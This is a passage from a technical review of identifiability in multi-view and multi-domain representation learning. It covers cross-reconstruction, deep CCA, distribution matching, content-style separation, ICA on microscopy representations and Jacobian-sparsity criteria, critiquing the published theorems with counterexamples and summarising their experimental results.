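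The independence penalty substantially worsened the clustering. Putting every sample in one cluster would score 0.40, since the largest class makes up 40% of the data. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos point out that the private factors depend on the class, contrary to the penalty's assumption, but this can't be the whole explanation. Rescaling c_k by the covariance of its class gives a standard Gaussian vector that is independent of the class, so the same data also fit a model with independent factors. If the random networks preserve c_k, the encoders could have satisfied the penalty without losing the class. Difficulty training with the penalty is at least as plausible a cause.

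The results on the rotated and noisy digits were similar. From the noisy images alone, clustering accuracy at λ = 0.1 was 0.98 with cross-reconstruction and 0.97 with both correlated autoencoders and the unpenalized method of Lyu and colleagues. At λ = 0.9, it was 0.87 with cross-reconstruction, 0.49 with correlated autoencoders and 0.62 with the unpenalized method. Deep generalized CCA again scored 0.97 without reconstruction. The independence penalty reduced accuracy to about 0.21, even though Lyu and colleagues reported a low classification error for the rotated view.

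The theorem doesn't cover this test either. The encoders had ten outputs, but a label with ten values has only nine uncorrelated, nonconstant, mean-zero functions, so at least one of the whitened outputs must depend on something other than the digit's identity. A researcher who expects a categorical shared factor should use one fewer output than there are categories.

### Results on speech

For a test with two real modalities, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos used speech recordings and measurements of the speaker's tongue and lips. Both reflect the phoneme (the unit of sound being spoken) and the speaker's identity. To focus on the phoneme, they followed earlier work and supplied its label as a third view during training. They trained on five speakers and tested whether a nearest-neighbor classifier could identify other speakers' phonemes from the two modalities.

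| Method | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlated autoencoders | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Cross-reconstruction had the best single score, at the highest weight tested, but the method of Lyu and colleagues did better at all four lower weights. More reconstruction also helped the correlated autoencoders, the opposite of its effect on the synthetic data. Linear CCA for several views scored 0.35 and deep generalized CCA scored 0.46.

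These scores are weak evidence about unsupervised recovery. When the label is a view, cross-reconstruction trains the speech encoder to predict the label, which is ordinary supervised learning. Raising λ gives that task more weight. This may account for much of the improvement from 0.51 to 0.63.

The third view also breaks the model's independence assumption. Even given the phoneme, the sound and the tongue movements both depend on the speaker, so the private factors are not conditionally independent. Predicting one recording from the other therefore rewards encoding the speaker, and only the requirement to agree with the label view discourages this.

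### When no single view determines the shared factor

*Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* independently tests the method in a setting that violates partial invertibility. One view is an invertible function of a + c and the other of b + c, where c is shared and a and b are private, so neither view determines c. The study measured how well a linear regression on the encodings predicted each view's sum, across five families of latent distributions.

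On synthetic data, R² was between 0.79 and 0.93 for cross-reconstruction and between 0.98 and 0.99 for deep CCA. On rendered images, cross-reconstruction scored 0.89 and 0.80 for the two views, while deep CCA scored 0.98 for both. Since the target included private variation, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse recovery of c. But the results do show that cross-reconstruction has no general advantage over deep CCA when noise obscures the shared factor in every view.

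### Why the shared factor is unique

The theorem explains what one particular learning problem recovers. Karakasis and Saad prove something more basic about the model itself. Suppose every v_k is partially invertible and the views are conditionally independent given g. Let w be any other variable with the same two properties:

- Every view determines w, so w = f_k(x_k) for each k.
- The views are conditionally independent given w.

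Then w = φ(g) for some invertible function φ.

The proof uses the leakage argument twice to show that g and w determine each other. Given g, the first two views are independent. Each view determines w, so w is independent of itself given g. It must therefore be constant for each value of g, which makes it a function of g. The same argument with g and w exchanged shows that g is a function of w.

The first property is Gács and Körner's requirement and the second is Wyner's. For a continuous g, both measures of common information are infinite, so comparing numbers of bits cannot single out g. The proof does not need this comparison, or any assumptions about smoothness, dimension or the conditional means of the views.

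Uniqueness suggests a way to check a trained encoder. On new samples, a researcher can test whether the views' encodings agree and whether the views are independent given the encoding. In the random-sign example, an encoder that records only whether g is above its median passes the first test but fails the second, because |x_1| and |x_2| are still equal within each half. The second test detects a coarsening that squared error cannot. In practice, testing conditional independence between thousands of activations is difficult, and agreement on real data is never exact.

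The result also limits what we can learn from the latent factor model about two language models whose activations each determine the whole sentence. Because the shared factor is unique, it must be the sentence itself. Topic alone is not a valid g, since the activations remain dependent once the topic is fixed.

### What remains open

Karakasis and Saad list four gaps in the theory, one of which concerns factors that no single view determines but all the views together do. The earlier example with views (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U) is such a case. They know of no identifiability theorem or algorithm for it. Any method that recovered such a factor would need several views each time it was used, whereas partial invertibility allows an encoder to work from one.

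A second gap is the recovery of private factors, which requires an assumption beyond conditional independence. As with content and style, replacing c_1 with c_1 + g leaves the data unchanged and keeps the private factors independent given g.

*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) adds a sparsity assumption and identifies both shared and modality-specific variables individually. But it requires each modality to share nothing with at least one other modality. No variable can then be common to all modalities, which excludes the problem of finding g in two views. Another approach is to place conditions on how factors act rather than on how they are distributed.

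The third gap concerns finite samples. Cross-reconstruction doesn't prevent flexible networks from memorizing arbitrary codes for the training samples, and no result shows that the trained encoders converge to a function of g. Two recent papers narrow this gap for related methods:

- The convergence proof for ridge-regularized CCA in *Provable Affine Identifiability* assumes that the estimated covariances converge uniformly over all the encoders under consideration, which remains unproved for trained networks. Its main theorem also requires every canonical correlation between the latent vectors to be below 1, which excludes a shared factor that both views determine exactly.
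- *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* bounds the error in the recovered subspace by a quantity that shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The bound applies to encoders that are already fixed and correct. It leaves out the error from training them, which is the main uncertainty with neural networks.

The last gap concerns confounders that every view shares. If all the recordings in a study come from the same faulty scanner on the same day, the scanner's error is part of g by definition, and no agreement criterion can separate it from the brain's response. The same problem arises with two language models that use the same tokenizer. Adding a view that lacks the confounder, as the phoneme labels lack the speaker's identity, removes it from what all the views share. But the other views still share the confounder, so they are no longer conditionally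 independent given what remains. Yao and colleagues allow factors that only some views share, but they again require the mixing to be invertible.

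## Data without paired samples

The methods described so far require paired samples, which are often unavailable. Biologists, for example, can rarely measure both the active genes and the accessible stretches of DNA in the same cell, so they measure them in two different sets of cells. Such data give the separate distributions of x_1 and x_2, but not their joint distribution. A researcher therefore cannot estimate the covariance Σ_12, which CCA requires, or check whether two encoders produce matching outputs for the same sample.

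The usual substitute for paired samples is *distribution matching*. It assumes that the shared factor g has the same distribution in both datasets, and looks for encoders whose outputs also have the same distribution. If one dataset contains mostly hostile text and the other mostly friendly text, this assumption fails for tone, even if both models encode tone.

Matching distributions is a much weaker requirement than agreement on paired samples. In the earlier example with x_k = (g + 3c_k, g − 3c_k), suppose c_1 and c_2 have the same distribution. Then encoders that return c_1 and c_2 match perfectly, just as encoders that return g do. Paired samples would rule out the encoders that return c_1 and c_2, because c_1 and c_2 have zero correlation.

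### Linear mixtures

*Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures* (Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu, 2024) gives conditions under which matching is enough for linear mixtures. Each view is x_k = A_k(g, c_k), where the columns of A_k are linearly independent. The method looks for matrices Q_1 and Q_2 such that Q_1x_1 and Q_2x_2 are whitened, D-dimensional, and have the same distribution.

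To compare the distributions, a neural network f tries to tell which dataset an output came from. Training adjusts f to raise

E[log f(Q_1x_1)] + E[log(1 − f(Q_2x_2))]

and adjusts the matrices to lower it, with a penalty for departures from whitening. For the best possible f, this expression equals 2·JS − 2 log 2. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions, which is zero only when they are identical.

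The theorem needs one condition to stop private factors from leaking into the encoders' outputs and another to align the two encoders. The first, "modality variability", is roughly that if the encoders mix in private factors, their outputs cannot have the same distribution. In the example, this holds if g has a gamma distribution, c_1 a Laplace distribution and c_2 a uniform one, all shifted to mean zero. But as written, the condition covers only cases where both encoders leak. If c_2 has the same distribution as g, one encoder can return g and the other c_2, and their outputs will still have the same distribution. The proof needs the condition to exclude this case too.

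Without leakage, the outputs are Θ_1g and Θ_2g, where Θ_1 and Θ_2 are invertible matrices that can differ. Suppose tone is the only shared factor and its distribution is symmetric around zero. One encoder can return tone and the other minus tone. The output distributions match, but hostile sentences in one dataset get the same outputs as friendly sentences in the other. If g consists of several independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the two outputs can differ by any rotation.

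Timilsina and colleagues therefore require the components of g either to be independent and non-Gaussian or to have a box-shaped joint range. In both cases, no component may be symmetric around zero or have the same distribution as a rescaled version of another. The matrix M = Θ_1⁻¹Θ_2 must leave the distribution of g unchanged. The first requirement limits M to reordering and rescaling the components, and the second then leaves only the identity matrix.

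The method often struggled in applications, perhaps because real data violate these conditions. A few paired samples can replace the conditions. Each pair adds the constraint Mg = g for one value of g, so D pairs are normally enough to determine M. With 10 shared dimensions and 800 private dimensions per view, that means 10 pairs, whereas CCA needs 1,610. This comparison favors the new method because the new method also assumes unlimited unpaired data. Alternatively, if both datasets have the same mixing matrix, using one Q for both makes Θ_1 and Θ_2 equal.

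The researchers tested the second option on word translation. They used 300-dimensional vectors for 200,000 words in each language and looked up translations for 1,500 test words per language pair. Averaged over 14 translation directions, the top-ranked word was correct 54.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an earlier matching method without private factors. From Vietnamese to English, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 33.0%. Random guessing would almost never succeed, so matching recovered much of the missing pairing. The theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because there is no obvious reason why word vectors computed separately for each language would share a mixing matrix.

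Linear mixing also makes private factors easier to recover. If the private factors are independent of g, requiring the private outputs to be independent of the shared outputs identifies each private block up to an invertible matrix. The rotation that made this approach fail for nonlinear mixing is ruled out here because its angle depends on g, so it is not a linear map.

### Content and style in several domains

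Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, extend matching to nonlinear mixing and to any number of datasets, which they call domains. For example, photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals can form three domains, with pose as content and the type of animal as style. A single smooth, invertible function generates them all:

x_n = v(g, c_n).

The content g has the same distribution in every domain, while the distribution of the style c_n depends on the domain. Content and style are independent. An invertible encoder returns a content block a and a style block b. Block a must have the same distribution in every domain and be independent of b within each domain.

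These constraints cannot distinguish content from any part of the style that has the same distribution in every domain. For example, if dark fur is equally common in all three domains, fur color could count as content. The theorem therefore considers every set of content and style values that has positive probability in every domain and depends at least partly on style, and requires the probability of each such set to differ between at least two domains. Under this condition, the theorem states that a = γ(g) and b = δ(c_n) for invertible γ and δ, even with only two domains.

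But no continuous style can meet this requirement. Suppose style c is uniform between 0 and 1 in one domain and has density 2c on the same interval in the other. The distributions differ, yet both give probability ½ to styles between ¼ and ¾. A theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that for any finite number of continuous distributions, some set has probability ½ under all of them.

The conclusion can also fail because of the kind of rotation that made private factors unrecoverable with paired samples. If g consists of two independent standard Gaussian variables and c_n is a single number, the encoder can return b = c_n and a = R(c_n)g, which is g rotated by the angle c_n. This satisfies every constraint, but the content block a depends on style. No method can rule out this solution from unpaired data, however many domains there are. Pairs with the same content and different styles would rule it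 out, because a would differ within each pair.

Shrestha and Fu also address the case where the content and style dimensions are unknown. With paired samples, spare private dimensions could absorb a shared factor. Without pairs, spare style dimensions can absorb all the content, because a constant content block has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of any style block. Shrestha and Fu therefore give both blocks more coordinates than they should need, then choose the solution whose style block has the fewest nonzero coordinates. Storing content in the style block would take extra coordinates, so this choice favors moving it to the content block. Their theorem for this version uses the same condition on the domains, so it has the same gap.

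In practice, they train an image generator instead of an encoder. One network turns random noise into content for all domains, and a separate network for each domain turns independent noise into style. Because the domains share the content network, they all have the same content distribution. The training penalizes the absolute values of the style coordinates instead of the number of nonzero ones.

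One measure of style variety is the average perceptual distance between images with the same content but different styles. On animal faces, this distance was 0.50 for the method with the sparsity penalty and 0.16 for an earlier method, with similar image quality. However, the trivial solution with constant content would also score well, because style would then control the whole image. The images themselves are better evidence, since changing the content varied the animal's pose with the penalty but barely changed it without.

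Because all domains share one mixing function, the method suits collections of similar images, but not activations from two different models.

### Factors that appear in only one dataset

A researcher may also have a dataset from which the private factor is absent. In the model of Lopez, Huetter and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models*, a background dataset might contain untreated cells and a target dataset cells with altered genes:

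- Background: x = v(g, 0).
- Target: x = v(g, c).

Here g and c are vectors of independent standard Gaussian variables, and v is the same function in both datasets. g represents ordinary variation between cells, and c represents the effects of the genetic changes.

Even this is not enough for general mixing, and a rotation is again a counterexample. We can replace a two-dimensional g with R(c)g and have the mixing function undo the rotation. In the background dataset, c is 0, so g does not rotate and the distribution stays the same. The target dataset also keeps the same distribution, but the supposed shared factor now depends on c.

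Lopez and colleagues restore identifiability by requiring the mixing function to be continuous, injective and piecewise affine. On each piece of its domain, a piecewise affine function multiplies by a matrix and adds a shift. Neural networks with ReLU activations compute functions of this kind. The proof has two steps:

1. By a theorem of Kivva and colleagues, two such functions that generate the same target data from Gaussian factors differ only by an affine change of the factors. This change must preserve the standard Gaussian distribution, so it is an orthogonal matrix.
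2. The background data force the matrix to keep c at 0 wherever it was 0. It therefore maps (g, c) to (Rg + Sc, Tc) for some matrices R, S and T. Orthogonality requires TTᵀ = I and STᵀ = 0, so S = 0.

The new shared factor is then Rg and the new private factor is Tc, with no mixing between them. The same argument works when each dataset has its own private factor and lacks the other's.

This restriction rules out the counterexample because its angle varies continuously with c, and affine pieces cannot reproduce that variation exactly. But a large ReLU network can approximate the rotated model as closely as we like on any bounded region. With limited data, a researcher might not be able to tell that approximation from the true model, so the theorem guarantees less in practice than it seems to.

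In simulations with five shared and five private factors, the recovered blocks had correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with the right factors and 0.06 to 0.13 with the wrong ones. These results depended on knowing the number of dimensions in each block. When the model had 15 private dimensions instead of 5, its score for separating the blocks fell from 0.83 to 0.58, mainly because shared factors leaked into the private block. With 10 private dimensions, penalizing dependence between the blocks raised the score from 0.66 to 0.77, but a very strong penalty reduced it to 0.32. For linear mixing, however, the researchers proved that extra dimensions do not mix the blocks.

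### Biological variation and batch effects

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) look for separate factors in a single pooled dataset, without matching distributions. Their data are microscope images of stained cells, some of which have an altered gene. The images also differ for technical reasons, such as the microscope or the plate that held the cells, and biologists call these differences *batch effects*. The effect of altering a gene should be common to all plates, while a batch effect is specific to some.

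The researchers took representations from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder, which is a network that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. They whitened these representations and applied ICA. Independence alone cannot identify factors after general nonlinear mixing, so their theory assumes that certain functions nearly preserve distances. Such functions leave little ambiguity beyond a rotation, which ICA can resolve. They prove three results:

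- If optimally trained networks have the same outputs, and the part that computes outputs from representations nearly preserves distances, then the representations nearly agree across training runs, up to rotation, reflection and shift.
- If representations nearly agree up to a linear transformation, ICA can reduce the remaining ambiguity to the order and signs of the coordinates.
- If the true factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, the process that generates the data nearly preserves distances, and the network reconstructs its input perfectly, then ICA approximately recovers the true factors.

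In tests on independently trained networks, ICA was less effective than the theory might suggest. For one pair of masked autoencoders, it achieved 59% of the error reduction of the best rotation fitted on paired samples. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, it achieved only 25%.

To test generalization in the microscopy data, Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered cells from controls and tested them on plates not in the training data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random control. Guessing would score 0.5.

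| Altered gene | Original | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The average gain over the original representation was 0.042, with 0.027 from whitening and 0.015 from ICA. A rotation adds no information, but it can help these classifiers because their decision trees split on one coordinate at a time. ICA also concentrated the useful information. The most important quarter of the coordinates scored 16% higher than the rest in the original representation, 33% higher after whitening and 39% higher after ICA.

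It is less clear how demanding the test was, because the main text describes training on 80% of the plates, while the appendix describes training on one plate and testing on the rest.

The theorems give a reason to try ICA, but they don't establish that it separates biology from batch effects in OpenPhenom. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption about distances is hard to test. A network that has to guess the hidden parts of an image is also unlikely to reconstruct it perfectly. Some plates contain only controls, so gene alteration and plate are not independent, although the third theorem requires them to be.

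No theorem identifies which coordinates are biological, either. The classifiers select them using labels, so the evidence for separation is experimental. ICA made the effects of altered genes easier to detect on new plates. But the scores don't measure how well the selected coordinates predict the plate, so those coordinates may still contain batch effects.

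## Conditions on how factors act, not on how they are distributed

ICA identifies factors by their distribution, so its guarantee fails when the factors are dependent, as gene alteration and plate were in the microscopy data. Another approach relies on which factors influence which observed coordinates. It assumes almost nothing about the factors' distribution, only that they can vary freely.

To compare two models this way, a researcher stacks their activations for each sentence into one vector x = v(z), where z = (z_1, …, z_n) contains all the factors. Each view becomes one group of coordinates in x. A private factor still influences only one group, but private factors can now be strongly correlated with one another.

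The derivatives ∂x_i/∂z_j form a table called the Jacobian of v, with a row for each observed coordinate and a column for each factor. The *Jacobian support* is the set of entries that are nonzero for some value of z. It shows which factors can change which coordinates.

This table can resolve ambiguities that the factors' distribution does not. Suppose x_1 = g and x_2 = c. If we replace c with c′ = c + g, then x_2 = c′ − g, so x_2 depends on two factors instead of one. A preference for fewer influences therefore rules out c′, whatever the distribution of g and c.

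### Mechanistic independence

In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2026) define several criteria of this kind and prove a recovery theorem for each. A factor can be a single number or a block of numbers, such as the position and color of one object in an image.

| Criterion | Requirement | When it fails for images of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint influence (Type D) | No observed coordinate responds to two factors | Shadows, reflections, transparency or partial occlusion |
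| Non-nested influence (Type M) | The coordinates that one factor's component influences never include all those that another factor's component influences | An object is visible only through its reflection |
| Sparsity gap (Type S) | Latent coordinates that mix the factors always give the Jacobian more nonzero entries | For one-number factors, only if they share more than half of their pixels |
| No interaction (Type H_n) | Every n-th derivative that involves two different factors is zero | For n = 2, whenever the image is not an exact sum of one image per object |

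Disjoint influence is the strongest criterion and implies all the others. If factors have no interactions at order n, they also have none at order n + 1. The sparsity gap implies non-nested influence if the coordinates within each factor are chosen to make the Jacobian as sparse as possible.

The sparsity gap can hold even when factors influence some of the same coordinates. For example, let x_1 = x_2 = z_1, x_3 = z_1 + z_2 and x_4 = x_5 = z_2. Each factor influences three coordinates. Moving the factors in opposite directions can keep x_3 fixed, but it changes the other four coordinates, so any mixture of the factors influences at least four coordinates, more than either factor alone.

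With three factors, checking every pair is not enough. Matthes and colleagues give an example equivalent to

x_1 = z_1 − z_3, x_2 = z_1, x_3 = z_2 − z_1, x_4 = z_2, x_5 = z_3 − z_2, x_6 = z_3.

Each factor influences three coordinates, and mixing any two factors influences more than three. But moving all three factors together changes only three coordinates, x_2, x_4 and x_6, so there is no gap. Changing x_1 to z_1 + z_3 restores the gap, because the changes in x_1, x_3 and x_5 can then no longer all cancel.

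### Why disjoint influence identifies the factors

The theorem for disjoint influence also requires each factor to be *irreducible*, meaning that its directions cannot be split into two groups that influence different coordinates. The learned decoder v̂ must be able to generate every observation that v can, and its learned blocks ẑ_1, …, ẑ_K must also have disjoint influence. Both v and v̂ must be smooth and have smooth inverses near each point. If the number of learned blocks is correct, each block then matches one true factor near each point, up to an invertible function.

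For the proof, write the true factors near some point as a smooth invertible function of the learned blocks. By the chain rule,

Ĵ = J B,

where J and Ĵ are the Jacobians of v and v̂, and B contains the derivatives of z with respect to ẑ.

Suppose z_i is a single number that depends on two learned blocks, with nonzero derivatives b and b′. A coordinate that depends on z_i, with nonzero derivative a, depends on no other true factor, so its derivatives with respect to the two learned blocks are ab and ab′. Both are nonzero, which contradicts the assumption that no coordinate depends on two learned blocks. If z_i has several dimensions, the same calculation splits its directions into two groups that influence different coordinates, which contradicts irreducibility.

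Each true factor therefore depends on only one learned block. Because B is invertible, every block must account for at least one factor, so the match is one-to-one if there are as many blocks as factors. If there are fewer blocks than factors, some blocks contain several whole factors, but no factor is split across blocks. The proof does not use the distribution of z.

The factors are also the connected components of a graph that has a node for each latent coordinate and an edge between two nodes if some observed coordinate depends on both. For example, suppose x_1 = z_1, x_2 = z_1 + z_2, x_3 = z_2 and x_4 = z_3. An edge joins z_1 and z_2 because x_2 depends on both, and z_3 has no edges, so the factors are (z_1, z_2) and z_3. If we replace z_3 with z_3′ = z_3 + z_1, then x_4 = z_3′ − z_1 and all three nodes are connected.

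Under the theorem's conditions, Matthes and colleagues prove that no change of latent coordinates produces more connected pieces than there are factors, and any change that mixes factors produces fewer. So the factors are the pieces in the coordinates that give the most pieces. A similar result holds for additive mixing if we join dots whose mixed second derivative is nonzero. For non-nested influence, we join two dots when one influences every coordinate the other does, but the result holds only in the original latent coordinates.

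### In what sense the mixing may be non-invertible

Matthes and colleagues describe their results as covering non-invertible mixing, but unlike partial invertibility, their condition doesn't allow a view to discard a private factor. The mixing function must be injective near each point, so any small change to the factors changes the observation. Different factor values may produce the same observation only if they are far apart. For example, swapping two identical balls leaves an image unchanged, and a robot's joint looks the same after a full turn. But if one ball hides another, small movements of the hidden ball don't change the image, so the guarantee covers only images in which both balls are visible.

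Extending the match from small neighborhoods to all the data requires further conditions. Suppose topic ranges from 0 to 3 and tone from 0 to 1. A decoder could use one region of codes for topics below 2, with topic in the first coordinate, and a separate region for topics above 1, with topic in the second coordinate. Topic and tone are separate within each region, but no single coordinate represents topic throughout. The global theorem in an earlier version of *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) did not exclude this decoder. The 2026 version excludes it by requiring v̂ to be a covering map, which roughly means that every observation has the same number of codes.

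To test non-invertible mixing, Matthes and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 300,000 images of two balls that never overlapped and differed only in position and color. The decoder added the outputs of two networks, one for each block of the code. Over five runs, a score for how well the blocks separated the balls averaged 99.6 out of 100, after the researchers matched each ball to the nearest one in the reconstruction. The encoder's output still jumped in places. Some jump is unavoidable because if the balls gradually exchange positions and colors, the final image is identical to the first, so each block has to switch to the other ball somewhere along the way.

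The sparsity gap is harder to use because searching for the sparsest Jacobian is intractable. The researchers instead penalized the product of each observed coordinate's sensitivities to every pair of blocks. They trained 120 models on simulated data with two, three or five factors. The penalty worked when the factors shared few coordinates, but training ended in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew. The penalty can also favor the wrong factors, according to the 2025 version. If two factors strongly influence the same coordinate, a mixture that weakens this influence can incur a lower penalty than the true factors, even if it adds many small influences elsewhere.

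### Shared and private factors from the Jacobian support

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to recover groups of factors under weaker structural assumptions. For a group A of observed coordinates, they define the *latent index set* I_A as the set of factors that influence at least one coordinate in A. The factors shared by two groups A and B are those in I_A ∩ I_B.

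Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The mixing function v is smooth and injective everywhere, with a smooth inverse on its range. This excludes the two identical balls.
- Every combination of factor values has positive density.
- The mixing is sufficiently nonlinear. If a coordinate responds to m factors, its row of the Jacobian must take m linearly independent values at different points. The learned factors also must not cancel a true influence everywhere.
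- The learned model reproduces the data distribution, and its Jacobian support has no more entries than the true one.

The theorem then states that, after renumbering the learned factors:

- **Intersection:** factors in both I_A and I_B do not depend on learned factors that are in only one of them.
- **Symmetric difference:** factors in only one of the sets do not depend on learned factors that are in both.
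- **Complements:** factors in I_A alone do not depend on learned factors in I_B alone, and vice versa.

A companion theorem recovers the Jacobian support up to the order of its columns, and the statement about intersections follows from it. If a shared factor z_i depends on a learned factor ẑ_j, then the coordinates in both groups that respond to z_i also respond to ẑ_j. Because the learned support matches the true one, factor j must influence both groups. Shared factors therefore depend only on learned shared factors.

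### An example with one shared factor

Let z_2 be tone, which both models encode, and let z_1 and z_3 each be a feature private to one model. Every coordinate in group A depends on factors 1 and 2, and every coordinate in group B depends on factors 2 and 3. Then I_A = {1, 2} and I_B = {2, 3}.

| True factor | Learned factors it may depend on, according to the theorem | Learned factors the argument allows |
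|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| z_2 | 2 | 2 |
| z_3 | 3 | 2 and 3 |

The theorem's claim about tone is correct, but its claim about the private factors is false. We can replace z_1 with z_1 + a(z_2), where a is any smooth function, and have the mixing function undo the change. Group A still responds to factors 1 and 2, and group B is unaffected, so the Jacobian support stays the same. All the theorem's conditions still hold, but the learned private factor now depends on tone. The proof fails in this case because it relies on z_1 and z_2 being independent, which the theorem does not assume.

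Zheng and colleagues also state a theorem that all three factors in this example can be recovered individually, but the same replacement contradicts it. The support therefore allows only the shared factor to be recovered, as with paired views whose factors are dependent. Yao and colleagues also recover such intersections from overlapping views, but they require each view to determine all of its own factors, whereas here only the stacked vector has to determine its factors.

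The first three criteria of Matthes and colleagues fail in this example because every coordinate that depends on z_1 also depends on z_2. Additive mixing can still help. If x is the sum of a curved function of z_1, one of z_2 and one of z_3, replacing z_1 with z_1 + a(z_2) generally creates an interaction between the factors, which violates the additive criterion. If these functions curve enough in different directions, even the private factors can be recovered.

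### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Zheng and colleagues add a penalty to the loss of a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from a code whose distribution stays close to a chosen prior. In its ideal form, the penalty is α‖Ĵ‖_0, where ‖Ĵ‖_0 is the number of entries in the support of the learned Jacobian. A count has no useful gradient, so in the image experiments they penalize the sum of the derivatives' absolute values. They stress that the true Jacobian doesn't have to be sparse, because the penalty only guides training.

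But the penalty can favor a support smaller than the true one. Suppose some coordinate x_a in group A always rises with z_1. The learned model can use x_a as its first factor and leave the other two unchanged. Then x_a responds to one learned factor instead of two, and no other coordinate responds to more factors than before. This model fits the data perfectly and still recovers tone, but its supposed private factor is just the raw measurement x_a. The theorem excludes this model only by assuming that the learned factors never cancel a true influence everywhere.

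A more extreme case is

x_1 = z_1 + z_2 and x_2 = z_1 − z_2.

If each coordinate is its own group, both index sets are {1, 2}. Both factors are then in the intersection and neither is private, so the theorem provides no way to separate z_1 from z_2. The linear mixing also violates the nonlinearity condition, but a nonlinear function in which both coordinates depend on both factors would have the same index sets.

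Here the penalty favors using x_1 and x_2 themselves as the learned factors, because this reduces the support from four entries to two. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the two groups share nothing. If z_1 and z_2 are independent standard Gaussian variables, x_1 and x_2 are also independent, so no amount of data could contradict this conclusion. Gács and Körner's definition and Wyner's would also give zero common information, even though z_1 and z_2 each influence both coordinates.

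### What the experiments found

Zheng and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples from nonlinear mixtures with three, four or five dimensions. The table gives the average correlation between the true factors and the matching learned ones.

| Penalty and data | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian sparsity | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| No penalty | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Penalty on mixed second derivatives | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
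| Penalty on non-orthogonal Jacobian columns | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Jacobian sparsity, but every factor influences every coordinate | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The sparsity penalty clearly helped, and adding noise to the data lowered its scores by only about 0.01. But penalizing mixed second derivatives, which encourages additive mixing, worked about as well. The last row shows that the pattern of influence matters, as the theory predicts.

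The researchers also measured how well groups of factors that should be separate predicted one another. These scores were consistently lower than the reference score for entangled factors, even between shared and private factors. Sparsity may not be the only reason, because variational autoencoders usually have a prior with independent coordinates, which discourages the mixture z_1 + a(z_2).

Zheng and colleagues tested the Jacobian sparsity penalty on images by adding it to three existing generative models, and compared it with a sparsity penalty on the codes. The table gives a disentanglement score that is highest when each learned coordinate predicts only one factor. Each cell lists the scores with no added penalty, with sparse codes and with a sparse Jacobian.

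| Model | Shapes3D | Cars3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.484 / 0.477 / 0.575 | 0.135 / 0.113 / 0.144 | 0.345 / 0.325 / 0.384 |
| Diffusion model | 0.901 / 0.891 / 0.947 | 0.250 / 0.241 / 0.256 | 0.676 / 0.684 / 0.667 |
| Adversarial network | 0.710 / 0.707 / 0.712 | 0.319 / 0.294 / 0.320 | 0.306 / 0.314 / 0.324 |

Jacobian sparsity improved eight of the nine scores, but every gain was smaller than the original model's standard deviation over three random seeds. The evidence for a benefit on images is therefore weak, and the test did not involve shared and private factors.

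### Is sparse influence plausible for activations?

Pixels are natural coordinates for an image, but the coordinates of a language model's activations can be arbitrary. In the residual stream, the running sum that each transformer layer takes as input and adds to, one can often rotate the activations and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's output. A feature that influenced three coordinates may then influence all of them. Neurons inside a layer are less arbitrary as coordinates, but many respond to several unrelated features.

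Networks also seem to represent more features than they have coordinates. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates in its residual stream, and Zheng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 12,288 features on it. No smooth function can map 12,288 freely varying factors into 768 coordinates without losing information, even near a single point. Recovery might still be possible if only a few features are active at a time, but that would violate both papers' assumption that the factors vary freely.

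Linearity is another obstacle. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, models the mixing as linear. If the mixing is linear, the theorem of Zheng and colleagues doesn't apply to any coordinate that responds to two or more features. The additive criterion also fails, because it requires curvature. Zheng and colleagues argue that real networks are too nonlinear for the linear model to recover the true factors.

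They cite Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2025, as evidence that their approach works for language models. In their own test on GPT-2 small, this method left 62 features permanently inactive, compared with 207 and 439 for two standard methods. But Farnik and colleagues penalize the influence of a layer's input features on its output features, rather than the influence of features on neurons. Having few inactive features also doesn't show that the active ones are the true factors.

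Sparse influence is more plausible when it describes which factors influence which whole models. Rotating one model's activations doesn't change which factors influence that model, so I_A and I_B stay the same. The important zeros in the stacked Jacobian are then whole blocks, such as the one for z_1 when it doesn't influence the second model. Theorems about the hidden states of language-model agents build on this condition. A penalty that counted influenced models instead of influenced coordinates wouldn't depend on rotation, and using x_a as a factor would no longer lower it.

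However, a researcher cannot confirm the true pattern by inspecting a trained decoder, because decoders with different supports can fit the same data. If each model's activations determine the whole sentence, every factor is shared and there are no zero blocks.

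## Shared and private factors in the hidden states of language-model agents

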